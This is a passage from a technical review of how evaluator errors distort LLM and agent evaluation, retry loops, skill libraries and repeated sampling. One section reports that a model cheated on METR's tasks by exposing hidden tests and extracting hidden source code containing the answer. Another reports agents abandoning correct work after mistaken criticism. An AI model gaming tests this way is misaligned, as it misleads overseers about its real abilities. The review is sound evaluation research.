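The judges accepted failed patches from strong agents more often than failed patches from weak agents for the same problem. The rank correlation between an agent's test score and this tendency averaged 0.82. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that judges miss more of a strong model's wrong answers. Judges therefore tend to exaggerate the gain from an upgrade, because the better version gets more false passes.

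In 20 comparisons of an old version with a new one, the judges overstated the improvement by 2.8 points on average. Unequal error rates added 6.8 points, but the shrinkage from J offset part of that. Counting each judge separately gives 60 comparisons, and in 11 of them the judge's scores led to a different decision than the tests did. In three of the 11, the judge's scores missed a statistically clear improvement that the tests showed. In the other eight, they showed one that the tests could not establish. For example, when developers changed the configuration of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, its test score fell by 0.4 points, but its score rose by 8.0 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and by 9.6 with GPT-6 Sol.

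None of the 20 pairs produced a statistically clear reversal. The reported difference had the wrong sign in 11 of the 60 comparisons, but simulated judges with no bias between agents produced about as many wrong signs. Some of the apparent false passes may also be due to errors in the tests, especially for strong agents, because more of their patches that fail the tests are likely to be correct. Independent human reviewers have not yet checked the patches.

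A clear reversal did occur on τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests. One agent led by nine points under the official marking, which checks the final state of a database. One of Li's four judges put the other agent ahead because that judge penalised a procedural habit that the official marking ignores. Whether this is an error depends on whether the procedure was supposed to count.

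### Correcting a score

If the error rates are known, anyone can recover the true score by solving the first equation for r:

true score = (reported score − p) / J.

For STRICT's 18%, this gives (0.18 − 0.02)/0.80, or 20%. LENIENT's 34% also becomes 20%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. To estimate p and f, a researcher needs a calibration set, a sample of answers that the evaluator and human graders have both marked.

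The weak point of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that dividing by J magnifies errors. An error of one point in the reported score becomes an error of 1.25 points after correction if J is 0.8, and of 5 points if J is 0.2. Mistakes in the estimated error rates are magnified in the same way. If STRICT's false-pass rate is estimated at 5% instead of 2%, the corrected score is 16.9% instead of 20%. A poor judge with 40% false passes and 40% false fails would report 44% for the same model. Overestimating that judge's false-pass rate by three points gives a corrected score of 5.9%, and underestimating it by three points gives 30.4%. An overestimate of six points gives a negative score. When J is zero, the reported score equals p for every model, so it contains no information about the true score.

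### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labelled sample but avoids the division. It calculates the evaluator's pass rate in the sample minus the share of answers that are correct, then subtracts that difference from the evaluator's score on all the answers. Suppose people mark 200 answers and find 40 correct, while LENIENT passes 68 of the 200. LENIENT's pass rate is 14 percentage points too high in the sample, so PPI lowers its overall score from 34% to 20%.

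A refined version, PPI++, starts from the people's marks and uses the evaluator only to adjust them:

estimate = share correct in the sample + λ × (pass rate on all answers − pass rate in the sample).

The weight λ depends on how informative the verdicts are. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate relies increasingly on the people's marks. A bad evaluator then does not improve the estimate, but it does not make it wildly unstable either.

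*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the variance of each method, which make it possible to compare STRICT and LENIENT. The table assumes a true score of 20%, a very large number of judged answers, and 200 randomly chosen answers that people have also marked.

| Method | 95% margin with STRICT | 95% margin with LENIENT |
|---|---|---|
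| People's marks alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.7 | ±6.1 |
| PPI | ±3.1 | ±5.0 |
| PPI++ | ±3.1 | ±4.1 |

STRICT is more useful here, although both evaluators have the same J. Most answers are wrong, so the correction depends mainly on the false-pass rate, and 200 human labels determine a rate of 2% more precisely than one of 18%. With LENIENT, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than those labels alone. At a true score of 80%, the two columns would swap.

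Real judges can be much less informative. Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, to estimate how often Claude Opus 4 beat each of three rivals. Two LLM judges predicted the votes, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the team treated a tenth of the 414 to 494 votes per pairing as the labelled sample. The average 90% interval was 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. For the uncorrected scores, the intervals never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data in three of the six combinations of judge and pairing.

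Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human marks alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers.

### When Rogan–Gladen is better

PPI has smaller margins only if the labelled sample resembles the rest of the answers. Suppose half of the answers in the sample are correct, but only 20% of the new answers are. LENIENT passes 58% of the sample, which is eight points too high, and 34% of the new answers. PPI subtracts the eight points and gives 26%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 20%, because it uses the two error rates, which don't depend on how many answers are correct.

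Lee and colleagues confirmed this by simulation. They kept the true score of the test answers at 50% and varied the true score of the calibration answers from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a rival method that converts a judge's numerical scores into expected human marks, but reports the same weakness in it. When the calibration set contained 30% or 70% correct answers, the rival method was off by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below one point.

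A third approach, maximum likelihood, estimates the true score and both error rates together by finding the values that best fit all the data. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This can introduce some bias if the range is wrong, but it stops a few unrepresentative labels from producing extreme estimates. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version with separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

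### Reusing one calibration set

Rogan–Gladen needs only p and f, so we can measure an evaluator once and correct every later model's score with the same two numbers, but only if the evaluator's error rates stay the same from model to model. Reusing the numbers saves a great deal of labelling.

In the earlier example, the model with a true score of 60% scored 50.0%, and the one at 55% scored 54.8%. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on the second model gives 50% and 55%. The second score is now right, but the first has not changed, so the wrong model still leads. Li shows that the remaining error is d / J(old), which here is −9.6 points / 0.96 = −10 points. If J(old) were 0.4, the same d would cause an error of −24 points.

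For the coding agents, Li found that correcting a new version's score with the old version's error rates increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. When Li repeatedly resampled the tasks, nearly a quarter of the resamples gave a J of zero or less for at least one old version, which makes the correction meaningless. In a separate set of 1,106 web-browsing attempts marked by experts, reusing the error rates increased the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

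*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where the correction strengthened a wrong conclusion. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Estimate of Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
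|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a separate set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a separate set for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared calibration set produced the worst estimate, with the true value well outside its interval. Separate calibration sets removed this false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size.

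Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, the difference between the two values, and a confidence interval for that difference. In biology, this check would have clearly warned against sharing a calibration set. It was less helpful in mathematics, where the models were almost exactly level. The interval for the difference included zero, so sharing a calibration set looked acceptable, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. A small difference in error rates can change the result of a close comparison even when the calibration set is too small to detect it.

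It is safer for people to mark both models' work on the same tasks, but the evaluator may then add little precision. In Li's simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, the judges' verdicts narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%. This is probably because two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ.

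### A gate that flags nothing

Companies also use evaluators as quality gates to flag faulty output before or after it reaches customers. The reported figure is then a defect rate, and a false pass is a defect that the gate misses. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In that paper, a "positive" is a defect, so a false negative is a false pass.

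In one batch of 100 test conversations, the gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot repair this result because it divides by J, which is zero for a gate that passes everything. Such a gate would report no defects regardless of how many conversations were bad.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing cannot put any limit on the true defect rate without separate human data. This is correct when nobody knows what share of defects the gate catches. If earlier tests had shown that it catches half of all faulty conversations, zero flags in 100 would be good evidence that fewer than about 6% were faulty. Here the absence of flags was uninformative because the false-pass rate was unknown. The human review then showed that this rate was extremely high.

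Most of the defects escaped because of how the company had built the gate, not because the LLM judge missed them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. But the gate didn't use the judge's notes or scores. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule, and all 220 passed.

When a gate flags some conversations, a correction is possible but can depend heavily on guesses. In another batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems, so Zhang and colleagues consider a gate that catches about 20% of defects and flags 10% of conversations. If it never flags a good conversation, the true defect rate is 0.10/0.20, or 50%. If it wrongly flags 5% of good conversations, the true rate is 33%. Nobody had measured the gate's false-fail rate, and the 20% is a share of recurring problems, not of individual conversations,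 so these figures only illustrate how large the undercount could be.

### Passes that break the rules

A few disputed passes can change a headline result far more than the examples so far suggest. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

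GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks it submitted code that exposed information about the hidden tests, and in one it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An automatic scorer could pass such a run, but the model had not solved the task in the way METR intended. The result depends on what METR does with these runs:

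| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates for GPT-5.6 range from 11.3 to 270 hours, a factor of about 24. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead of both.

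Counting a cheating run as a success is a false pass if the aim is to measure whether the model can do the work. Counting it as a failure is safer but could understate the model's ability, since the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. All three estimates also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected.

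METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were probably not far beyond those of the best existing systems.

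## How each error misleads an agent that acts on the verdict

When an AI agent checks its own work, it attempts a task, an evaluator gives a verdict, and the agent submits the work if it passed or revises it if it failed. A mistaken verdict therefore changes the work the agent submits, rather than just distorting a published score.

Suppose a coding agent has written the function from the earlier example, which gives the number of days in a month. If the function is wrong for February 1900 but passes the tests, the agent submits it and has no reason to look again. If the function is right but a faulty test expects 29 days in February 1900, the agent keeps working on it. It may notice that the test is wrong, make a harmless change, or break the function by changing it to pass the test.

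A false pass ends the loop with wrong work. A false fail adds at least one more round and puts correct work at risk, but the agent can still submit the right answer. Which error does more damage depends on how well the agent revises and how many rounds it gets.

### Reflexion's preference for false fails

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) contains an early explicit statement of this asymmetry. The method improves an agent's answers over several attempts without changing the model's weights. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong and reads it before trying again.

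For programming tasks, the model (GPT-4) also wrote the tests. It produced a range of tests from the task description, and a filter removed those that were not valid code. Up to six of the rest formed the test suite. The agent submitted the first program that passed them all, and the benchmark's hidden tests then determined whether it was correct.

Shinn and colleagues preferred false fails to false passes in this design because an agent may work out that a failed test is wrong and keep its program, but a false pass leads it to submit a wrong program too early. They tested the method on MBPP and on HumanEval, a similar set of short exercises, in Python and Rust.

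| Benchmark | GPT-4, single attempt | Reflexion | Passed programs that were wrong | Failed programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

The last two columns, which the paper labels false positives and false negatives, show the share of passed programs that were wrong and the share of failed programs that were correct. These differ from the false-pass and false-fail rates used here. If the columns describe first attempts, about 80% of which were correct on each Python benchmark, the false-pass rate was roughly 5% on HumanEval and 70% on MBPP.

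On HumanEval in Python, two in five of the programs that failed the tests were correct, yet the agent's score rose by 11 points. On MBPP in Python, it fell by three. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to false passes, but these can explain only why the score did not rise, because when a wrong first attempt passes, the agent submits what it would have submitted without any tests. MBPP in Rust had a similar share of wrong programs among those that passed, and the score there still rose. For the score on MBPP in Python to fall, either the agent spoiled some correct programs after false fails, or its first attempts happened to be worse than the single attempts in the comparison. The agent had many chances to spoil correct programs, since 59% of those that failed the tests on MBPP in Python were correct.

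Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the method on the 50 Rust problems. With tests but no written explanations, the agent solved 60%, the same as GPT-4 alone. With explanations but no tests, it solved 52%. Without a verdict, the agent could not tell when to stop, so it kept editing programs that were already correct. Each of these differences is only about four problems.

### What happened to 19 correct programs

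Wang and colleagues tracked individual false fails to see whether they did lasting harm. Their contest-programming system, CP-AGENT, generates extra test inputs and runs 16 simple but slow programs on them. If at least nine agree on an output, that output becomes the expected answer. These tests failed 19 correct programs. The researchers ran the agent from each of those 19 starting points, once with the generated tests and once without them.

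The agent succeeded both with and without the tests in 14 cases, and failed both times in five. It never succeeded without the tests but failed with them. The false fails slowed the agent instead, adding an average of 5.64 steps in the 14 successful cases. However, only those 14 cases could have shown a success turning into a failure, and finding none in 14 is compatible with a true rate of almost one in five.

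On one of the problems, the agent recovered from a false fail. Its solution used a correct formula but failed several generated tests. The agent compared the formula with a brute-force calculation on small inputs, repeated the comparison with duplicates and edge cases, searched for a larger counterexample, and checked whether it had rounded in the wrong direction. It found no error and kept the formula, and the contest site accepted the program.

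The agent could do this because it could check the formula without relying on the faulty tests. An agent that receives only the word "fail" has much less information. The 11 wrong programs that passed the same tests would have given the agent no reason to investigate.

Overall, the generated tests helped modestly. Adding them raised the share of problems solved on LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of contest problems, from 44.3% to 46.1% (three more of 167) and raised the average cost per problem from 2.7 to 4.3 cents.

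### A model of the retry loop

A simple model shows how much each error matters. Suppose 20% of an agent's first attempts are correct. The agent revises its work each time the evaluator fails it, with no limit on the number of rounds, and submits as soon as the work passes. A revision fixes wrong work 30% of the time and leaves correct work correct 90% of the time.

With STRICT, 94.8% of the submitted work is correct. With LENIENT, the figure is 66.1%.

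The gap comes from what happens to wrong work. In each round, STRICT passes 2% of it. The agent revises the other 98% and fixes 30% of that, or 29.4% of the total. The remaining 68.6% is still wrong and goes round again. A wrong item can leave this state only by passing or by becoming correct, so the probability that the agent fixes it before it passes is 29.4/(29.4 + 2), or 93.6%. With LENIENT, 18% passes in each round and the agent fixes 24.6%, so the probability is 24.6/(24.6 + 18), or 57.7%. In general, with g for the share of wrong work that a revision fixes,

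probability of a fix before a false pass = (1 − p)g / [(1 − p)g + p].

Correct work almost always ends up correct with either evaluator. STRICT sends 18% of it back for revision, but the agent introduces errors into only a tenth of that and usually fixes them in a later round. About 99.9% of the work that starts out correct is correct when the agent submits it.

STRICT's advantage builds up over repeated revisions. The next table gives the share of correct work when the agent can make only a limited number of revisions and then submits its latest version. The last column is for an agent that has no evaluator and uses every revision it is allowed.

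| Revisions allowed | STRICT | LENIENT | No evaluator, always revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 43.2% | 39.6% | 42.0% |
| 2 | 58.9% | 50.9% | 55.2% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| No limit | 94.8% | 66.1% | approaches 75.0% |

LENIENT does worse than no evaluator here because most early work is wrong, and LENIENT stops the agent from improving some of it. It does save effort, since the agent averages 1.6 revisions per task with LENIENT and 2.8 with STRICT.

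These results assume that errors occur at random and independently in each round. A systematic false fail is much worse in a long loop, because resubmitting does not help. Suppose that 18% of tasks have a test that rejects every correct program, and that STRICT makes no other false fails. Only a wrong program can pass on those tasks, so a loop with no limit always ends with wrong work. The overall share of correct work falls from 94.8% to 77.8%.

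Random false passes do more harm than false passes confined to certain tasks, because a wrong program gets a new chance to pass in every round. If LENIENT accepted anything on 18% of tasks and no wrong work on the rest, the share of correct work would be 85.6% instead of 66.1%.

### When strict checking does harm

The result reverses if the agent starts with mostly correct work, revises badly and gets only one chance to revise. Suppose 80% of first attempts are correct, and a revision still fixes 30% of wrong attempts but now spoils half of the correct ones. The agent submits the revised version without another check.

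| Share of all work | STRICT | LENIENT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and passed at once | 65.6% | 78.4% |
| Correct, wrongly failed, still correct after revision | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| Wrong, failed, fixed by revision | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| Total correct at the end | 78.7% | 84.1% |

With no check, 80% of the submitted work would be correct. STRICT lowers that share. The correct work it sends back makes up 14.4% of all the work, and the agent spoils half of it, which loses 7.2 percentage points. Repairs to wrong work gain only 5.9 points.

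With s for the share of correct work that a revision spoils, the effect of one round is

change in the share correct = (1 − r)(1 − p)g − r × f × s.

The round helps if the odds that the work is correct, before any verdict, are lower than [(1 − p)/f] × (g/s). The first factor measures how strongly a fail indicates that the work is wrong, and is about 5.4 for STRICT and 41 for LENIENT. The second measures the agent's skill at revising, and is 0.3/0.5 here. Following STRICT therefore helps only if fewer than about 77% of first attempts are correct, compared with about 96% for LENIENT.

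The same formula determines which evaluator is better when the agent has one revision. STRICT is better if the share of correct first attempts is below g/(g + s), which is 75% for the careful agent in the first example and 37.5% for the careless one here. An agent that revises repeatedly without any verdict also approaches this share of correct attempts. Editing without tests could therefore help an agent that starts at 20% and hurt one that starts higher, as it apparently did in the Rust experiment.

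Results are worst when the check is strict, the agent revises carelessly and there are few rounds. More rounds eventually favour STRICT again, because the agent can repair what it spoiled. With the careless agent, STRICT beats having no check from the second revision onward and overtakes LENIENT at the fourth (90.4% against 89.8%). With no limit on rounds, STRICT reaches 98.0% and LENIENT 91.2%.

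### Agents that give up correct work

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) measured how agents respond to mistaken criticism, which helps show whether an agent could realistically spoil half of the correct work it revises. The criticism came from simulated users rather than an automated evaluator, and all five models were from Google's Gemini family. But the situation resembles a false fail, since the agent has done correct work and is told that it is wrong.

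In one experiment, each model had 20 finished reports or calculations. A simulated user wrongly criticised the 15 that met the requirements and pointed out a real flaw in each of the other five. In total, the five models broke 41 of the 75 good drafts (54.7%) and fixed 24 of the 25 flawed ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke all 15 of its good drafts, while Gemini 4.0 Argon, the newest model, broke none.

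Coding agents did less damage. In sessions where an agent writes and tests code over several turns, Gemini 3.8 Flash edited its files after 80% of mistaken complaints but broke a working requirement only 5% of the time. 4.0 Argon edited its files after 57.9% of them and broke a working requirement 7.9% of the time. Most of the unnecessary edits wasted time without breaking anything. The retry model's 90% and 50% preservation rates therefore both roughly match rates seen in practice, though the coding figures come from small samples.

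These models seem to get very little information from a complaint without details. In another experiment, the agents judged whether a fixed patch met each of its requirements, then judged it again after a bare complaint. Their confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the requirement was met. They reversed 12.2% of their correct judgements that a requirement was met, although nobody had shown them a failing case.

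Telling an agent to stand firm is a poor remedy. Bui found that, on a set of difficult academic questions, stronger instructions not to back down made models reject more mistaken hints but also more valid ones. An agent given such instructions would keep more correct work after a false fail but fix fewer real mistakes after a justified one.

Bui proposes instead that the agent write down its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence before it reads any feedback. If a vague complaint then concerns a claim the agent was confident about, the agent keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent checks it and changes the work only if it finds an error. In the report experiment, agents using this method broke nine good drafts, down from 41, and still fixed 23 of the 25 flawed ones. Agents that wrote the same record after reading the criticism still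 broke 34 good drafts.

The table applies these rates to the retry model to show how the agent's behaviour affects the choice of evaluator. It assumes that 80% of first attempts are correct and allows one revision.

| Agent | Flawed drafts fixed | Good drafts kept | Correct at the end with STRICT | Correct at the end with LENIENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96% | 45.3% | 90.9% | 94.9% |
| With a record made beforehand | 92% | 88.0% | 96.3% | 94.9% |

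The standard agent does better with LENIENT, and the agent that keeps a record does better with STRICT. Both agents improve on the 80% they started with. The standard agent spoils over half of the good drafts it revises, but it still improves overall because it repairs nearly all of the flawed ones. It would probably repair fewer with most automated evaluators, because the simulated users explained what was wrong with the flawed drafts, whereas a fail with no explanation leaves the agent to find the error itself.

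### Lessons that agents keep

Some agents carry lessons from one task to the next, so a mistaken verdict can affect later work too. CP-AGENT stores each lesson as a failed program, the evidence that it failed, and a later version that passed. The lesson describes a bug that did not exist if the original fail was false, and includes a fix that does not work if the later pass was false.

In trials on 166 problems, stored lessons raised the share that CP-AGENT solved with its first submission from 50.6% to 60.2%. By the third submission the gap was only 1.2 points, so the lessons mainly helped it solve problems in fewer rounds. Wang and colleagues built the memory from older problems and froze it before these trials, so the results do not show whether mistaken lessons would accumulate during continuous use. Bui saw agents sometimes copy a user's mistaken complaint into a later record as if it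 were an established fact, which is one way such accumulation could start.

### A judge that decides which skills to keep

Other agents use a skill document, a set of written instructions for a type of task. One model proposes changes to the document, and an evaluator accepts or rejects each one, while the model's weights stay fixed. A false pass keeps a harmful change, and a false fail discards a helpful one.

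These systems normally test a change on questions with known answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, asked whether an LLM judge without the answers could take over. They assume that such a judge solves each question itself and passes an answer if it matches its own. Let c be the probability that the judge's own answer is right and k the number of possible answers. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options and are independent of the agent's mistakes, then

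false-fail rate = 1 − c,

false-pass rate = (1 − c)/(k − 1),

J = (ck − 1)/(k − 1).

On questions with four options, a judge that is right 60% of the time would have a false-fail rate of 40%, a false-pass rate of 13.3% and a J of 0.47. At 25%, which is no better than guessing, J is zero. When the judge and the agent tend to make the same mistakes, the false-pass rate is higher and J is lower. The model fits tasks with a single right answer, but not tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

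A judge's published accuracy can overstate c. Claude Sonnet scored 84.0% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Chen and colleagues counted only the questions it finished answering, and 62.6% when they counted the unfinished ones as unsolved.

A judge first passed a screening test if it scored a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question clearly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Different gates then controlled which changes an agent's skill document received. The error rates below use the gate with known answers as the reference.

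| Task | Gate | Bad changes accepted | Good changes rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Known answers | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Factual questions | Judge that passed screening | 0% | 44% | 82.5% |
| Factual questions | Judge that failed screening | 33% | 33% | 84.2% |
| Factual questions | Random | 33% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Mathematics | Known answers | 0% | 0% | 36.3% |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed screening | 50% | 50% | 23.8% |
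| Mathematics | Random | 25% | 25% | 35.0% |

On factual questions, the judge that passed the screening never accepted a harmful change, but it rejected 44% of the helpful ones, and its final score was lower than the random gate's. Avoiding false passes is evidently not enough if the agent loses too many improvements. The experiment is too small to rank these gates, though. Each gate had only three runs on factual questions, and the results for this judge and the random gate overlapped.

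The mathematics judge did more obvious harm. It tended to score wrong answers above correct ones, and both of its runs ended below both of the random gate's runs. Even the gate with known answers barely beat the random one on this task, so a good judge could have helped only a little.

### Mistakes in a skill library

Whether LENIENT or STRICT is better also depends on the share of proposed skills that are useful. Suppose an agent proposes 100 separate skills, of which 20 are useful and the rest harmful. On average, LENIENT keeps 3.2 more of the useful skills than STRICT does, but also 12.8 more of the harmful ones. If the effects of skills add up, LENIENT is better only if a useful skill helps more than four times as much as a harmful one hurts. If half of the proposed skills are useful, LENIENT is better whenever a useful skill helps more than a harmful one hurts.

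Over time, a false fail can become the harder error to notice. In a single task, the agent sees a fail and can investigate it, but nothing in the loop reveals a false pass. In a skill library, a harmful skill admitted after a false pass stays in use and can cause failures that somebody may trace back to it, while a useful skill discarded after a false fail produces no further evidence.

*Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in libraries that retire old skills. Agents no longer retrieve a retired skill, so later use cannot reveal that retiring it was a mistake. Some libraries retire a skill when a model scores about the same with and without it, on the assumption that the model no longer needs the help. But the scores are also about the same when the model fails both with and without the skill. In a test on Qwen3.6-27B, one such rule retired 57.5% of the skills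 for which the model failed both ways. Those skills needed repair, and retiring them made it look as if the model had already mastered the task.

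## How each error affects the choice among many attempts

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. A developer can collect many such attempts and use an evaluator to choose which one to submit. These attempts are independent, unlike those in a retry loop, because none of them uses the evaluator's verdict on an earlier one.

Suppose the model makes N attempts at a task. The developer submits one of those that pass, chosen at random, or nothing if none passes. Each attempt passes with probability

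s = r(1 − f) + (1 − r)p,

so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. A random choice among the passing attempts favours neither correct nor wrong ones. The submitted attempt is therefore correct with a probability equal to the precision of a pass, r(1 − f)/s, however many attempts passed. Multiplying the two gives

success probability = precision of a pass × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula and a more general one for attempts from several models.

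More attempts raise only the second factor. As N grows, that factor approaches 1 and the success probability approaches the precision of a pass, which is a ceiling that no number of attempts can lift. With a base rate of 20%, STRICT and LENIENT give these results:

| Attempts | STRICT | LENIENT | Perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 29.8% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 40.9% | 41.1% | 48.8% |
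| 4 | 49.9% | 46.7% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 78.6% | 56.7% | 89.3% |
| No limit | 91.1% | 57.6% | 100% |

With only one attempt, LENIENT does better because a false fail discards the only correct answer. A false fail does less harm with each further attempt, and STRICT does better from the fourth onward. After ten attempts, STRICT has submitted a wrong answer on 7.7% of tasks and no answer on 13.7%. LENIENT almost always submits an answer, but its answer is wrong on 41.7% of tasks.

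False fails mainly increase the number of attempts needed. A developer who keeps sampling until something passes needs 1/s attempts on average, which is 5.6 with STRICT and 2.9 with LENIENT. Eliminating STRICT's false fails would lower its average to 4.6 but raise the ceiling only from 91.1% to 92.6%, whereas eliminating its false passes would raise the ceiling to 100%.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, relate the ceiling to J. In the notation used here, their result becomes

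ceiling = r + r(1 − r) × J × (1/s).

The last factor is the average number of attempts until a pass. At a base rate of 20%, r(1 − r) × J is 12.8 percentage points for both evaluators, so the average improvement per attempt is the same. STRICT reaches a higher ceiling because the developer has to draw nearly twice as many attempts until one passes. We therefore can't tell from J alone which evaluator is better for this use.

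The first attempt that passes is as likely to be correct as one chosen at random from all that pass, so attempts after the first pass are wasted. In Iyengar's simulations on programming-contest problems, stopping at the first pass succeeded about as often and used 5% to 25% less of the budget.

All of this assumes that errors are random. Systematic false fails are worse, as in the retry loop. If STRICT rejected every correct answer on 18% of tasks and made no other false fails, its ceiling would fall to 75.9%.

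### Hard tasks and false passes

The base rate also varies from task to task. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. Iyengar calculates a lower figure for the actual problems, 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 in the sample.

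Variation in difficulty between tasks also lowers the ceiling. Suppose one task in five is easy, with 80% of attempts correct, and the rest are hard, with 5% correct. A single attempt still has a 20% chance of success overall.

| | STRICT | LENIENT |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of a pass, easy tasks | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| Precision of a pass, hard tasks | 68.3% | 22.3% |
| Success with ten attempts | 45.1% | 35.5% |
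| Ceiling | 74.5% | 36.9% |

On the hard tasks, more than three quarters of LENIENT's passes are false. With enough attempts, every hard task gets a pass, but usually for a wrong answer.

A pass is also less trustworthy when it follows several fails. If LENIENT passes the first attempt at a task, that attempt is correct 57.6% of the time. If it fails four attempts and passes the fifth, that attempt is correct only 22.5% of the time. The task is then almost certainly a hard one, because an easy task would usually have received a pass earlier.

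### Early measurements of the ceiling

In 2024, repeated sampling looked like a cheap way to make weak models perform like strong ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

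On MATH problems, where no test suite could pick out the correct answers, majority voting and reward models captured little of the gain from more attempts. Coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000, but the best result from these methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

The SWE-bench Lite measurement could not detect false passes, because the same tests that would select a patch also decided whether it counted as correct. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) separated these roles by using the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the evaluator and much larger test collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as the reference. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The researchers excluded tasks on which a program failed the original tests but passed the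 larger set, so false fails had almost no effect on the results.

The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on one attempt, so repeated sampling could not bring them up to that accuracy, however many attempts they made. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

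Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs and found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the previous finding, though the pattern looks opposite, because GPT-4o's mistakes are harder to catch but far less frequent.

### When a wrong submission has a cost

The success formula treats a wrong submission and an empty one as equally bad. Stroebl and colleagues considered cases where a wrong program does damage, for example by putting a bug into production. They gave a correct submission a value of 1, an empty one 0, and a wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They averaged the total over 1,000 random orderings of each model's 200 attempts.

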